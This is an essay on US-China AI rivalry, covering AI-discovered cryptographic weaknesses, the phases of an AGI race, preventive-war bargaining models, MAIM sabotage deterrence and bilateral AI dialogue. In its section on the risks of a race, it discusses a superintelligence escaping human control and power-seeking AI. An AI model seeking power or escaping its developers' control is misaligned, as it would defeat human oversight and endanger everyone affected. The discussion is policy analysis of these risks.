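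How long the advantage lasts depends on when somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Academics have taken very different amounts of time to match secret discoveries in cryptography. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, invented what later became RSA. GCHQ kept it secret and made little use of it, and American academics reinvented it four years later and built an industry on it. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, took longer to become public. IBM and the NSA knew about it by 1974, but academics did not publish it until about 1990. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a sufficiently good model will find such weaknesses when asked to look. If so, a new discovery is very unlikely to stay secret for sixteen years, and even four years seems unlikely.

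Chinese models can already do related work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Finland and China of 119 proposals for China's new standards. Of 556 security findings, the researchers credited Chinese models with helping to discover 63, including 25 that they rated critical. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63. This suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory will try to match the American discovery. It doesn't show that Z.AI could do so, because new proposals are much easier targets than algorithms that experts have attacked for decades.

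Washington may now try to protect the secret by limiting research. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on 6 December that the agency was also considering tighter restrictions. These could include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic and OpenAI had argued against such a policy the day before, saying that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Both companies have a commercial interest in that argument, but the Chinese results support it. As far as the public record shows, the NSA learned of these weaknesses from private companies, so a long halt would cut off the source of the government's head start.

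### The four phases

The discoveries came from models that outsiders had never seen, which makes it difficult to know how close anyone is to AGI. Stokes divides the path there into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

Several of Stokes's recommendations apply to a particular phase of the competition. While the United States and China are both still trying to build AGI, Stokes recommends that Washington balance AI that is useful now against long-term bets on AGI, and keep American technology out of Chinese AI development. When one country gets close, the other may consider a preventive attack. If China succeeds first, Stokes wants the United States to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology. That advice makes sense only if a monopoly on AGI could be brief. Once both countries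 have AGI, the advantage should go to whichever is better at applying it, in line with the conversion argument.

Researchers disagree about which part of this path is the most dangerous. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on the question with RAND. The resulting collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The two are hard to separate because ambiguity is one reason a government would race.

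Stokes accepts that the phases might blur if AGI does not arrive at a single, visible moment. In late 2026 they are hard to tell apart. If AGI already exists, as scholars argued in *Nature*, American companies have it, and Chinese companies a few months behind them probably do too. Both countries would then be in the final phase, although neither government acts as if the race were over. On a stricter definition, both are still pursuing AGI, or the United States is on the cusp of it and China can't tell.

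A better approach is to watch for particular abilities. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions based on benchmark tests were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Stokes similarly wants Washington to track performance thresholds for the best systems, along with the resources that go into them. Governments would agree more easily on such thresholds than on the meaning of AGI, but they would still have to find out what a rival's unreleased models can do.

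### Is China pursuing AGI?

Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one. This seems right, partly because Chinese officials, companies and scientists do not all want the same thing.

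Most official policy concerns putting AI to use. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A month earlier, the five-year plan had included a promise to explore paths to AGI. Chan's description may still be accurate, since a promise to explore something requires little and sets no deadline, but the goal is not absent from Chinese policy.

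Brookings describes Chinese companies as playing "a different game" from American ones, although they too are rushing to build leading general models. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's main objective. Such statements attract engineers and investors in China as they do in the United States, so spending might be a better guide to a company's aims. In February 2025 Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, over three years, which is much less than its American competitors spend. But a company that can't buy enough advanced chips will spend less on them whatever its ambitions, so the gap is weak evidence that AGI isn't Alibaba's main objective.

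Some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI is close. Yao Qizhi, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that everyone felt the era of AGI was coming faster than they had imagined. GMT8 Press' *The AGI era is coming faster than we imagine* (2025) also quotes Yao's warning that humans might find it hard to control a system smarter than themselves, and that AI safety has no theoretical guarantee. Yao was arguing for long-term work on safety and did not ask the state to reach AGI first.

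Outsiders can easily read more strategy into a rival's policy than its officials intended. An article on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, describes Donald Trump's 2019 executive order on AI as part of a drive for leadership in AGI, although the order dealt with AI in general. It also presents the Stargate data-centre project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 infrastructure order, which Joe Biden signed a week before the companies behind Stargate announced the project. American claims about a Chinese master plan for AGI need the same checking.

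### Lu Chuanying's objections

Lu Chuanying, whose earlier article accused Washington of trying to lock in its lead, questioned the whole discussion of AGI at the Shanghai Forum in May 2026. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, Lu (2026) objected that most definitions of AGI come from industry and technical communities, and that academics have reached no consensus on one. Lu also considered the usual timelines too optimistic, and worried about what would happen if companies kept spending heavily on chips and computing power without reaching milestones.

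Events since May have badly weakened the worry about milestones. The NSA and its partner agencies now state as fact that American models have solved some of the most complex open problems in mathematics, and the same generation of models has found new weaknesses in working cryptography. Lu could fairly reply that solving mathematical problems does not repay companies' loans. Companies are still in danger of never earning back their spending, but this is a financial concern and no longer evidence that the technology has stalled.

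Lu's objection to timelines is weaker than it was, though it can't be properly tested because Lu gave no date. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion had already noted in January that expert forecasts were getting shorter. Progress since then has made it harder to argue that AGI is a long way off, but it does not settle the matter, because mathematics and programming are unusually favourable fields for AI. A computer can check a proof or test a program, whereas diplomats and nurses get much slower and less certain feedback on their work.

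Lu's complaint about definitions is now more justified. In their December statement, the NSA and its partners call the models that companies sell today "Super Intelligence". Most researchers reserve that term for a technology that is still hypothetical, and many doubt that even AGI has arrived. Governments have joined companies in stretching the terms, and a Chinese official who took the American wording literally might conclude that the United States had already won the AI race.

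Lu contrasts an American approach centred on models with a Chinese one centred on applications, and thinks the two may eventually converge. One of Lu's own examples, the Genesis Mission, suggests that they have begun to. Lu lists it as part of the American approach, but this federal programme applies AI to scientific research and so has much in common with "AI plus". Chinese companies, meanwhile, are building general models about as fast as their supply of chips allows. Lu also wants governments to promote new forms of organisation, which both countries will need if Stokes is right that the hard part is putting AGI to use.

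## The race to superintelligence, preventive war and sabotage

Turning AGI into national power could take years, which a rival could use to catch up or to attack. Preventive war means fighting now because the enemy will be stronger later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published on the political science website Political Violence at a Glance, gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example, because the invasion aimed to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Superintelligence raises the same fear in a more extreme form, since some writers expect the first country to build it to gain a permanent advantage over all others.

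### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to make a deal that reflects this instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to do so. One reason is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, so their leaders may disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem (pp. 401–402). Nobody enforces agreements between states, so a state can't bind itself to keep a promise it will later have good reason to break.

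Suppose a declining state and a rising state are dividing something they both want, such as influence in East Asia, over two periods. Having all of it is worth 1 per period, and the winner of a war in the first period gets all of it in both. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state and 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the rising one.

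If the declining state gets 0.7 and the rising state 0.3 in each of the two periods, their totals are 1.4 and 0.6, and both prefer this to war. But if the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.2 by the second period, the rising state can then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, much more than the 0.3 it agreed to accept. It will demand a better deal. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the rising state's promise to keep to the split.

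The rising state can still offer everything in the first period, which is worth 1. After that, the declining state can count only on what it could get by fighting later:

| Declining state's chance of winning later | The most that peace is worth to it | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 | 1.3 | A bargain exists |
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.3 | It fights |
| 0.5 or 0.2, equally likely | (1.4 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | 1.3 | It fights |

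In the last case, the declining state goes to war despite a 50 percent chance that peace would have been better. With these numbers, it fights whenever it puts the chance of the steeper decline above one-third. Nobody in the example has miscalculated or wants conquest for its own sake.

Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem, and Powell (2006) showed that all three arise from a large, rapid shift in power. Speed matters because the rising state can compensate its rival for a small decline but not for a collapse. Cai Cuihong's claim that AI could compress decades of change into a few years is therefore directly relevant to the risk of war, and the opacity she describes puts governments in the bottom row of the table. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's model to superintelligence and also concludes that commitment problems are the larger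 danger.

It is less obvious which country is the declining power. China is the rising power in Allison's account, but the United States leads in AI. If superintelligence conferred dominance, China would have the stronger reason to attack first.

A related problem arises when the side that strikes first has a better chance of winning. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back (p. 402). Let *f* be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if the other side does. No peaceful deal can hold without outside enforcement if *f* − *s* is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war (p. 403). With chances of 0.7 and 0.4 and costs of 0.1 each, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the combined cost of 0.2, so at least one side will always be tempted to attack. If the costs double, such a deal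 becomes possible.

Fearon thought cases this extreme were rare and found that even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

Hidden strength can cause war even without a commitment problem. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once (pp. 398–399). The two estimates added up to more than 1, so Russia saw no need to compromise. Japan could not correct the Russians by revealing its plan, because that would have spoiled it. A government with a powerful secret AI system has the same difficulty, because proving what the system can do may show its rival how to defend against it.

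### Nuclear weapons and the cost of attacking

The worked example assumed that war does little damage. If the damage to the declining state were 0.5, fighting now would be worth 0.9, while peace would be worth at least 1, the value of the first period. The declining state would then keep the peace even if it expected to lose everything later. China and the United States can destroy each other's cities, so war would do enormous damage to both.

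Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in the collection on the AGI race that Perry World House and RAND commissioned. He argues that AGI is very unlikely to end this mutual vulnerability (pp. 21–32). To end it, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys make such a strike very hard, and a threatened state can add more of them. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so even a superintelligent planner couldn't know its chance of success.

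A complicated operation can easily fail even when each step is very reliable, which supports his argument. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Planners could add backups, but a single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities.

Fearon uses North Korea to show that a larger economy gives a country little advantage against nuclear weapons (p. 26). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more about the issue can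 outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea is an imperfect example because its conventional weapons could devastate Seoul long before it had nuclear ones, as Fearon partly acknowledges in a footnote, but his argument about bidding doesn't depend on this example.

He also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If everything is possible, he writes, the only rational policy is to destroy every AI project at once (p. 23). Racing to be first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such a system.

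*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. The paper points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real danger. Humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do, because it applies equally to every imaginable threat.

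A preventive attack would happen before superintelligence existed, but both sides of this argument focus on what it could eventually do. China would have to attack an America whose nuclear weapons still worked, and America would face the same risk in attacking China. Even if superintelligence could one day make those weapons useless, they would still make attacking today more dangerous.

Nuclear deterrence is weakest when leaders believe that their country's survival is at stake. In the example, losing everything in the second period counted as 0, so peace was worth at least 1. Suppose war now causes losses of 1.2, so that fighting is worth 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2. The declining state would normally accept peace. But if its leaders think that a superintelligent rival would destroy their country, they may value that future at −1. Peace is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, which is less than 0.2, so they fight.

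Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than the technology itself. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring (p. 40). He doubts that Washington could follow this advice, because AI companies speak much more loudly than the government and attract investors by promising extraordinary results.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

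In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that a great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before the rival could use it to dominate. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, which would make a race less tempting. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

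Under MAIM, the declining state can stop its rival from becoming overwhelmingly strong. This addresses the commitment problem, because the rising state no longer has to promise restraint. If the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.7 in the second period, peace can be worth up to 1.6 to it (1 + 0.7 − 0.1), compared with 1.3 for war.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out several conditions for keeping such a standoff stable:

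- Governments can see enough of each other's leading projects to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work, with inspections to settle doubts.
- The projects remain vulnerable, so a government can't protect one and then finish it in safety.
- Data centres are far from cities, which would limit the deaths if someone attacked one.
- Each side knows in advance which activities will bring a response and how severe it will be, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

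The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can observe enough for the threat to work. Satellite photographs don't show which model a data centre is training, and rivals can't examine unreleased models like those behind the recent cryptographic discoveries.

A simple game shows why this matters so much. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the result for a country that may secretly bid for dominance, and the second is the result for its rival. The numbers are invented, but they reflect a large gain if the bid succeeds, a serious loss if it fails, and a smaller loss to the rival for carrying out sabotage.

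| | Rival sabotages | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country bids for dominance | −5, −1 | 10, −10 |
| Country refrains | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival can see what the country is doing, it needs to sabotage only real bids. The country then gets −5 from a bid and 0 from restraint, so it refrains and no sabotage takes place. If the rival can't see, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the rival always holds back, the country does better by making a bid, which gives the rival a reason to sabotage. The threat of sabotage then makes the country refrain, and the rival no longer has a reason to sabotage.

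A forum post called *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. That can't be literally true of a game like this one, because the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. In this game's equilibrium, the country bids 10% of the time and the rival sabotages about 71% of the time. The post's broader warning about miscalculation is still justified, because most of the sabotage hits a country that was doing nothing wrong.

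Even governments with good intelligence may not agree on what to look for. The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors, which then make further improvements even faster. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival saw an intelligence explosion under way. But they also suggest that its early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents play a crucial part in building new AI. Both countries would therefore already have crossed a red line drawn at AI that helps with AI research. Drawing the line at AI that does most of the research would require measuring AI's share of the work.

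The threat also has to be credible. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone will recognise, whereas under MAIM it has to act first, on the basis of an intelligence estimate, against a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Citing Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's sceptical *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), Rendall and colleagues say it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also question whether anything short of war would stop a project for good. If the project recovers in a few months, the saboteur has to accept the same risks again.

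Secrecy makes limited sabotage less risky but less useful as a deterrent. Computer systems often fail on their own, so a developer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and learn nothing about its rival's resolve. It may also blame its rival for an accident and retaliate. Mueller notes that covert attacks are also hard to deter by threatening punishment, because the attacker hopes to stay unidentified (pp. 37–38).

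The strangest part of the proposal may be that states would stay vulnerable on purpose. Mueller describes this as a possible way to reassure a rival but doubts that the United States could do it (p. 39). American AI companies have many sites, some of which duplicate others, and their owners would resist orders to leave them exposed. The Cold War superpowers were vulnerable because they had no reliable way to stop incoming missiles, not by choice. Mueller also mentions that a state that wants to deter attacks may, contrary to the condition about remote sites, place valuable facilities near civilians so that an attack on the facilities looks more likely to cause a wider war (p. 37).

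Hendrycks and his co-authors deny recommending attacks, because in their view MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) develop this reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and that stabilising measures can turn the temptation into deterrence. If they are right about the temptation, critics need to explain why unmanaged sabotage would be safer than agreed limits.

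The historical evidence for an impulse to attack preventively is mixed. The United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. It let the Soviet Union build its first bomb without attacking, and in 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test but decided against it. Governments have therefore let rivals acquire the most destructive weapons in history, even when they had a chance to prevent it. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that an atomic bomb gave the Soviet Union parity at most, while superintelligence might give its owner supremacy.

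China might not want to sabotage an American project. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to use it better (p. 34). Under that strategy, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to steal. China's record of following American models within months makes the strategy plausible, but it would mean that only the United States was threatening sabotage under MAIM. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also controversial in China. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai called such analogies a "trap" in the title of their 2025 article.

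### Would a faster race be safer?

MAIM would slow or stop the last stage of the race. Sarah Kreps argues for nearly the opposite, a quick and fairly open race, in the Perry World House collection (pp. 5–8). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments know that something important is coming but can't judge how far their rivals have got. A quick, fairly open race would shorten this period. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

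Kreps also hopes that AGI will help governments avoid misunderstandings. It could simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or how far sanctions would spread, and rivals using similar simulations might come to expect similar consequences. Fearon gives a reason to doubt this when he argues that no system could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe (p. 24). Kreps's hope requires only partial agreement about likely consequences, which is more realistic than predicting war, but two governments could agree on a wrong forecast.

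Her case depends on moderate openness, with published test results and visible signs of how much computing power a developer uses. She admits that a state may end up worse off if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own. Pressure for secrecy is likely to grow as the systems become more useful to armed forces. A race could then be both fast and secretive, and governments would have less time to correct their mistakes.

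Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem (pp. 9–19). He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025, companies that once held back models for many months had cut outside testing to days or weeks. Brundage accepts that some of this reflected better procedures, but companies were also releasing products with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

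He worries about a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone understands it. He also fears that a state might attack because it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. This is the exception in the worked example, where leaders prefer even a terrible war to the future they expect. Brundage adds that the Cold War superpowers had years to develop hotlines and a common understanding of deterrence, while the balance in AI can change within weeks.

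Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about timing. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Brundage's date may prove too early, but progress since 2025 has made Kreps's estimate look much too late. A shorter wait should be good news on Kreps's theory, but for Brundage it means that governments have almost no time left to agree on safety standards.

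Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume instead that the leading powers will reach major AI milestones at nearly the same time and that any temporary lead will be uncertain (pp. 44–45). This would remove much of the danger, because without a sudden shift in power the rising state has no great advantage to misuse and the declining state has less reason to attack. China's lag of some months fits this assumption, provided that nobody can turn such a short lead into lasting dominance.

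They worry more about civilian and military AI becoming impossible to tell apart, which makes traditional arms control very difficult. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI recognisable features, such as special hardware or digital watermarks. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos and left space rockets above ground (p. 48), so outsiders could tell the two apart.

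The rocket example shows that deliberate choices can make a technology easier to monitor. But armies buried their missiles to protect them, so they gave up nothing by making the difference visible. A watermark on military AI would bring its user no such benefit, and a state planning a surprise would have good reason to leave it out. The proposal also does little about a commercial model that becomes powerful enough to frighten a rival before any army uses it.

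Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards (pp. 35–39). These methods partly conflict, since a state can't make its data centres both very safe from attack and vulnerable enough to calm its rival. Sharing technology may reassure a rival, but it also strengthens that rival. In terms of the worked example, the added strength is also a reason to share, because a declining state that remains strong doesn't have to rely on anyone's promises. Mueller thinks the ability to identify a covert attacker has no such drawback.

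### From anarchy to hierarchy

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence creates three risks. The country that starts the race could lose it. The race could cause a war, through automated weapons, uncertainty about the balance of power or fear that the balance is shifting. The winner could also lose control of its own system. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because no previous weapon could pursue aims of its own.

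A clear victory would also change the condition from which most theories of international relations begin. That condition is anarchy, in which even the strongest state faces others that can resist it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, in which one authority stands above the rest. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might become that authority.

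Hierarchy would in one sense solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a dominant state could enforce agreements among the others. While anarchy lasts, though, the prospect of hierarchy is an extreme form of the same problem. A country on the way to dominance might sincerely promise to rule gently and leave other governments in place, but nobody could enforce that promise once the country was dominant. Its rivals would therefore have to decide whether to resist while they still could.

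Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe. He thought Washington could then use its strength to build an international safety system. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would neither launch a preventive war nor refuse Washington's terms, and that an American government would use its lead to improve safety. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power within the United States, a danger overlooked in the usual talk of democratic victory.

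The third risk depends on whether developers can give a superintelligent system the aims they intend, and experts disagree widely about this. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That includes systems well short of superintelligence, and such an AI would not necessarily succeed in gaining power. Still, the survey shows that concern about losing control of AI extends well beyond a few campaigners.

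Competition makes the problem worse because the most reckless developer can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers who know that others may go ahead also have less reason to wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

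If leaders took the risk of losing control of a superintelligence seriously, it should weaken the case for racing, since a government that expects the winner to lose control has nothing to gain from winning. But the same belief gives a rival more reason for sabotage, because a badly controlled American system could threaten China even if no American meant it any harm.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a two-sided race to superintelligence exists yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. They also see Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls, including its approval of H200 exports,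 as a sign that even the United States has not been racing consistently.

Some of this evidence has weakened since Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026. The November rule on rented chips and the NSA's reported curbs on encryption research look more like the controls and secrecy they said were missing. China's public restraint is also ambiguous, because a government planning to catch up quietly would behave in much the same way.

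Their warning about provocation applies even if Beijing's aims are unclear. China might start racing because it believes the United States already is, and each side could then point to the other's response as proof that it had been right. Rendall and colleagues recommend that Washington share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

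## When rivals cooperate on AI

China and the United States make agreements about AI while they compete over it. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Cai Cuihong expects shared dangers to restrain the two countries, but they cooperate on very few of the many dangers they share. Qi Haotian's 2025 article *Beyond dualism* offers a theory of which dangers lead them to cooperate.

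### Four types of AI relations

Qi defines the level of a risk as how much harm it could do (p. 66). Some official schemes also count how likely the harm is, but he leaves probability out because it overlaps with the other property he uses, identifiability. Tests and audits identify many technical faults early, but they often miss harm that comes from several systems interacting or that builds up over years (pp. 65–66).

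Qi expects governments to lean towards cooperation when they can identify a risk, because they either trust each other more or see the same threat (pp. 68–69). When they can't, misunderstanding grows and they lean towards distance or confrontation. The level of risk affects how far they go in either direction. This gives four types of relation (pp. 69–70), which Qi illustrates with five main examples (pp. 71–76):

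| Type | Level of risk | Identifying it | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and prevention (监管防控) | High | Easy | AI and nuclear weapons |
| Joint development (协同发展) | Lower | Easy | AI in farming and other green industries |
| Racing and confrontation (竞赛对抗) | High | Hard | Large language models; military modernisation |
| Cautious isolation (谨慎隔离) | Lower | Hard | The electricity that AI computing uses |

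Rivals can cooperate on regulation and prevention without trusting each other. Qi calls this "negative cooperation" (消极合作) because the governments only want to avoid a disaster, and they may do no more than share information and agree on emergency procedures. Joint development is more ambitious. In farming, for instance, rich and poor countries share data and models for watering crops and forecasting pests, and a failure does limited damage.

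Qi attributes the race in language models to Americans who believe the winner will dominate the world, and says that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 strengthened their case for controls (pp. 73–74). Autonomous weapons and AI-run cyberattacks could start or widen a conflict by accident, yet the American armed forces see them as a way to stay ahead (pp. 74–75). Electricity use doesn't directly threaten anyone's security, so each country deals with it alone (pp. 75–76).

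Two governments can also rate the same risk differently, because the level of risk is partly a matter of opinion (p. 68). If they can identify the risk, the one that rates it lower wants to cooperate while the other takes precautions (p. 70). Qi's example is personal data, which the European Union protects more strictly than the United States. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and a replacement came only after the United States improved its protections (p. 77).

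If the governments can't identify the risk well and rate it differently, they take unequal safety measures and friction between them grows. On autonomous weapons, the United States emphasizes preventing unintended consequences more than Russia does, while Russia sees the weapons as a possible "game changer" and resists limits in UN talks (pp. 77–78).

### Problems with the examples

The electricity example doesn't fit the theory well. Power companies meter data centres, and the International Energy Agency publishes forecasts of their demand, so the risk is fairly easy to identify. Qi also rates it as low, so the theory should predict joint development. Qi could answer that the long-term effect is hard to foresee, because cheaper AI may encourage so much extra use that total consumption rises (p. 76). But nearly every technology has long-term effects that are hard to foresee, so an analyst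 could move almost any case into the "hard to identify" half of the table.

The language model example has a different problem. The Americans Qi cites want to win because they expect the winner to gain power at the loser's expense, and they would still want to win if both governments could identify every risk. A simpler explanation is that rivals cooperate where neither has much to gain by cheating. Neither country benefits from a machine that launches nuclear missiles by mistake, so each gives up little by promising not to build one.

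Qi is also unclear about who must be able to identify the risk. Engineers in Shanghai may find a fault in their own system that nobody in Washington can see. In relations between states, what a rival can find out usually matters more than what the developer knows.

### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (p. 58). The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides never held a second round under Biden. But in Lima in November 2024, the presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this statement in nearly the same words. It didn't provide for inspections or limit AI that advises the people who make the decision.

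Donald Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks in Beijing in May 2026. Four months later, officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York. Roytburg reported that at those talks the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but Qi cites an earlier Chinese news report that also used "first" for the Geneva meeting.

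Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later Xi said at the White House that people must always control AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi also urged the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He was probably referring to chip controls, since Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests.

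Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments published what they did agree on in separate short statements over the following day.

### The American and Chinese texts

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements:

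| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of "SI" | To discuss the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese statement or in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the agreement in English. When the presidents met again in November, Trump proposed cooperation on 超级智能 (super intelligence) and Xi spoke of 人工智能 (AI), according to the official Chinese account, so Beijing seems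 willing to translate Trump's term but not to adopt it.

The difference could matter if, for example, a missile's target-recognition software failed and caused an accident. That software is certainly AI, but few people would call it superintelligence, so Chinese officials could say that the channel covered the accident and American officials could say that it didn't.

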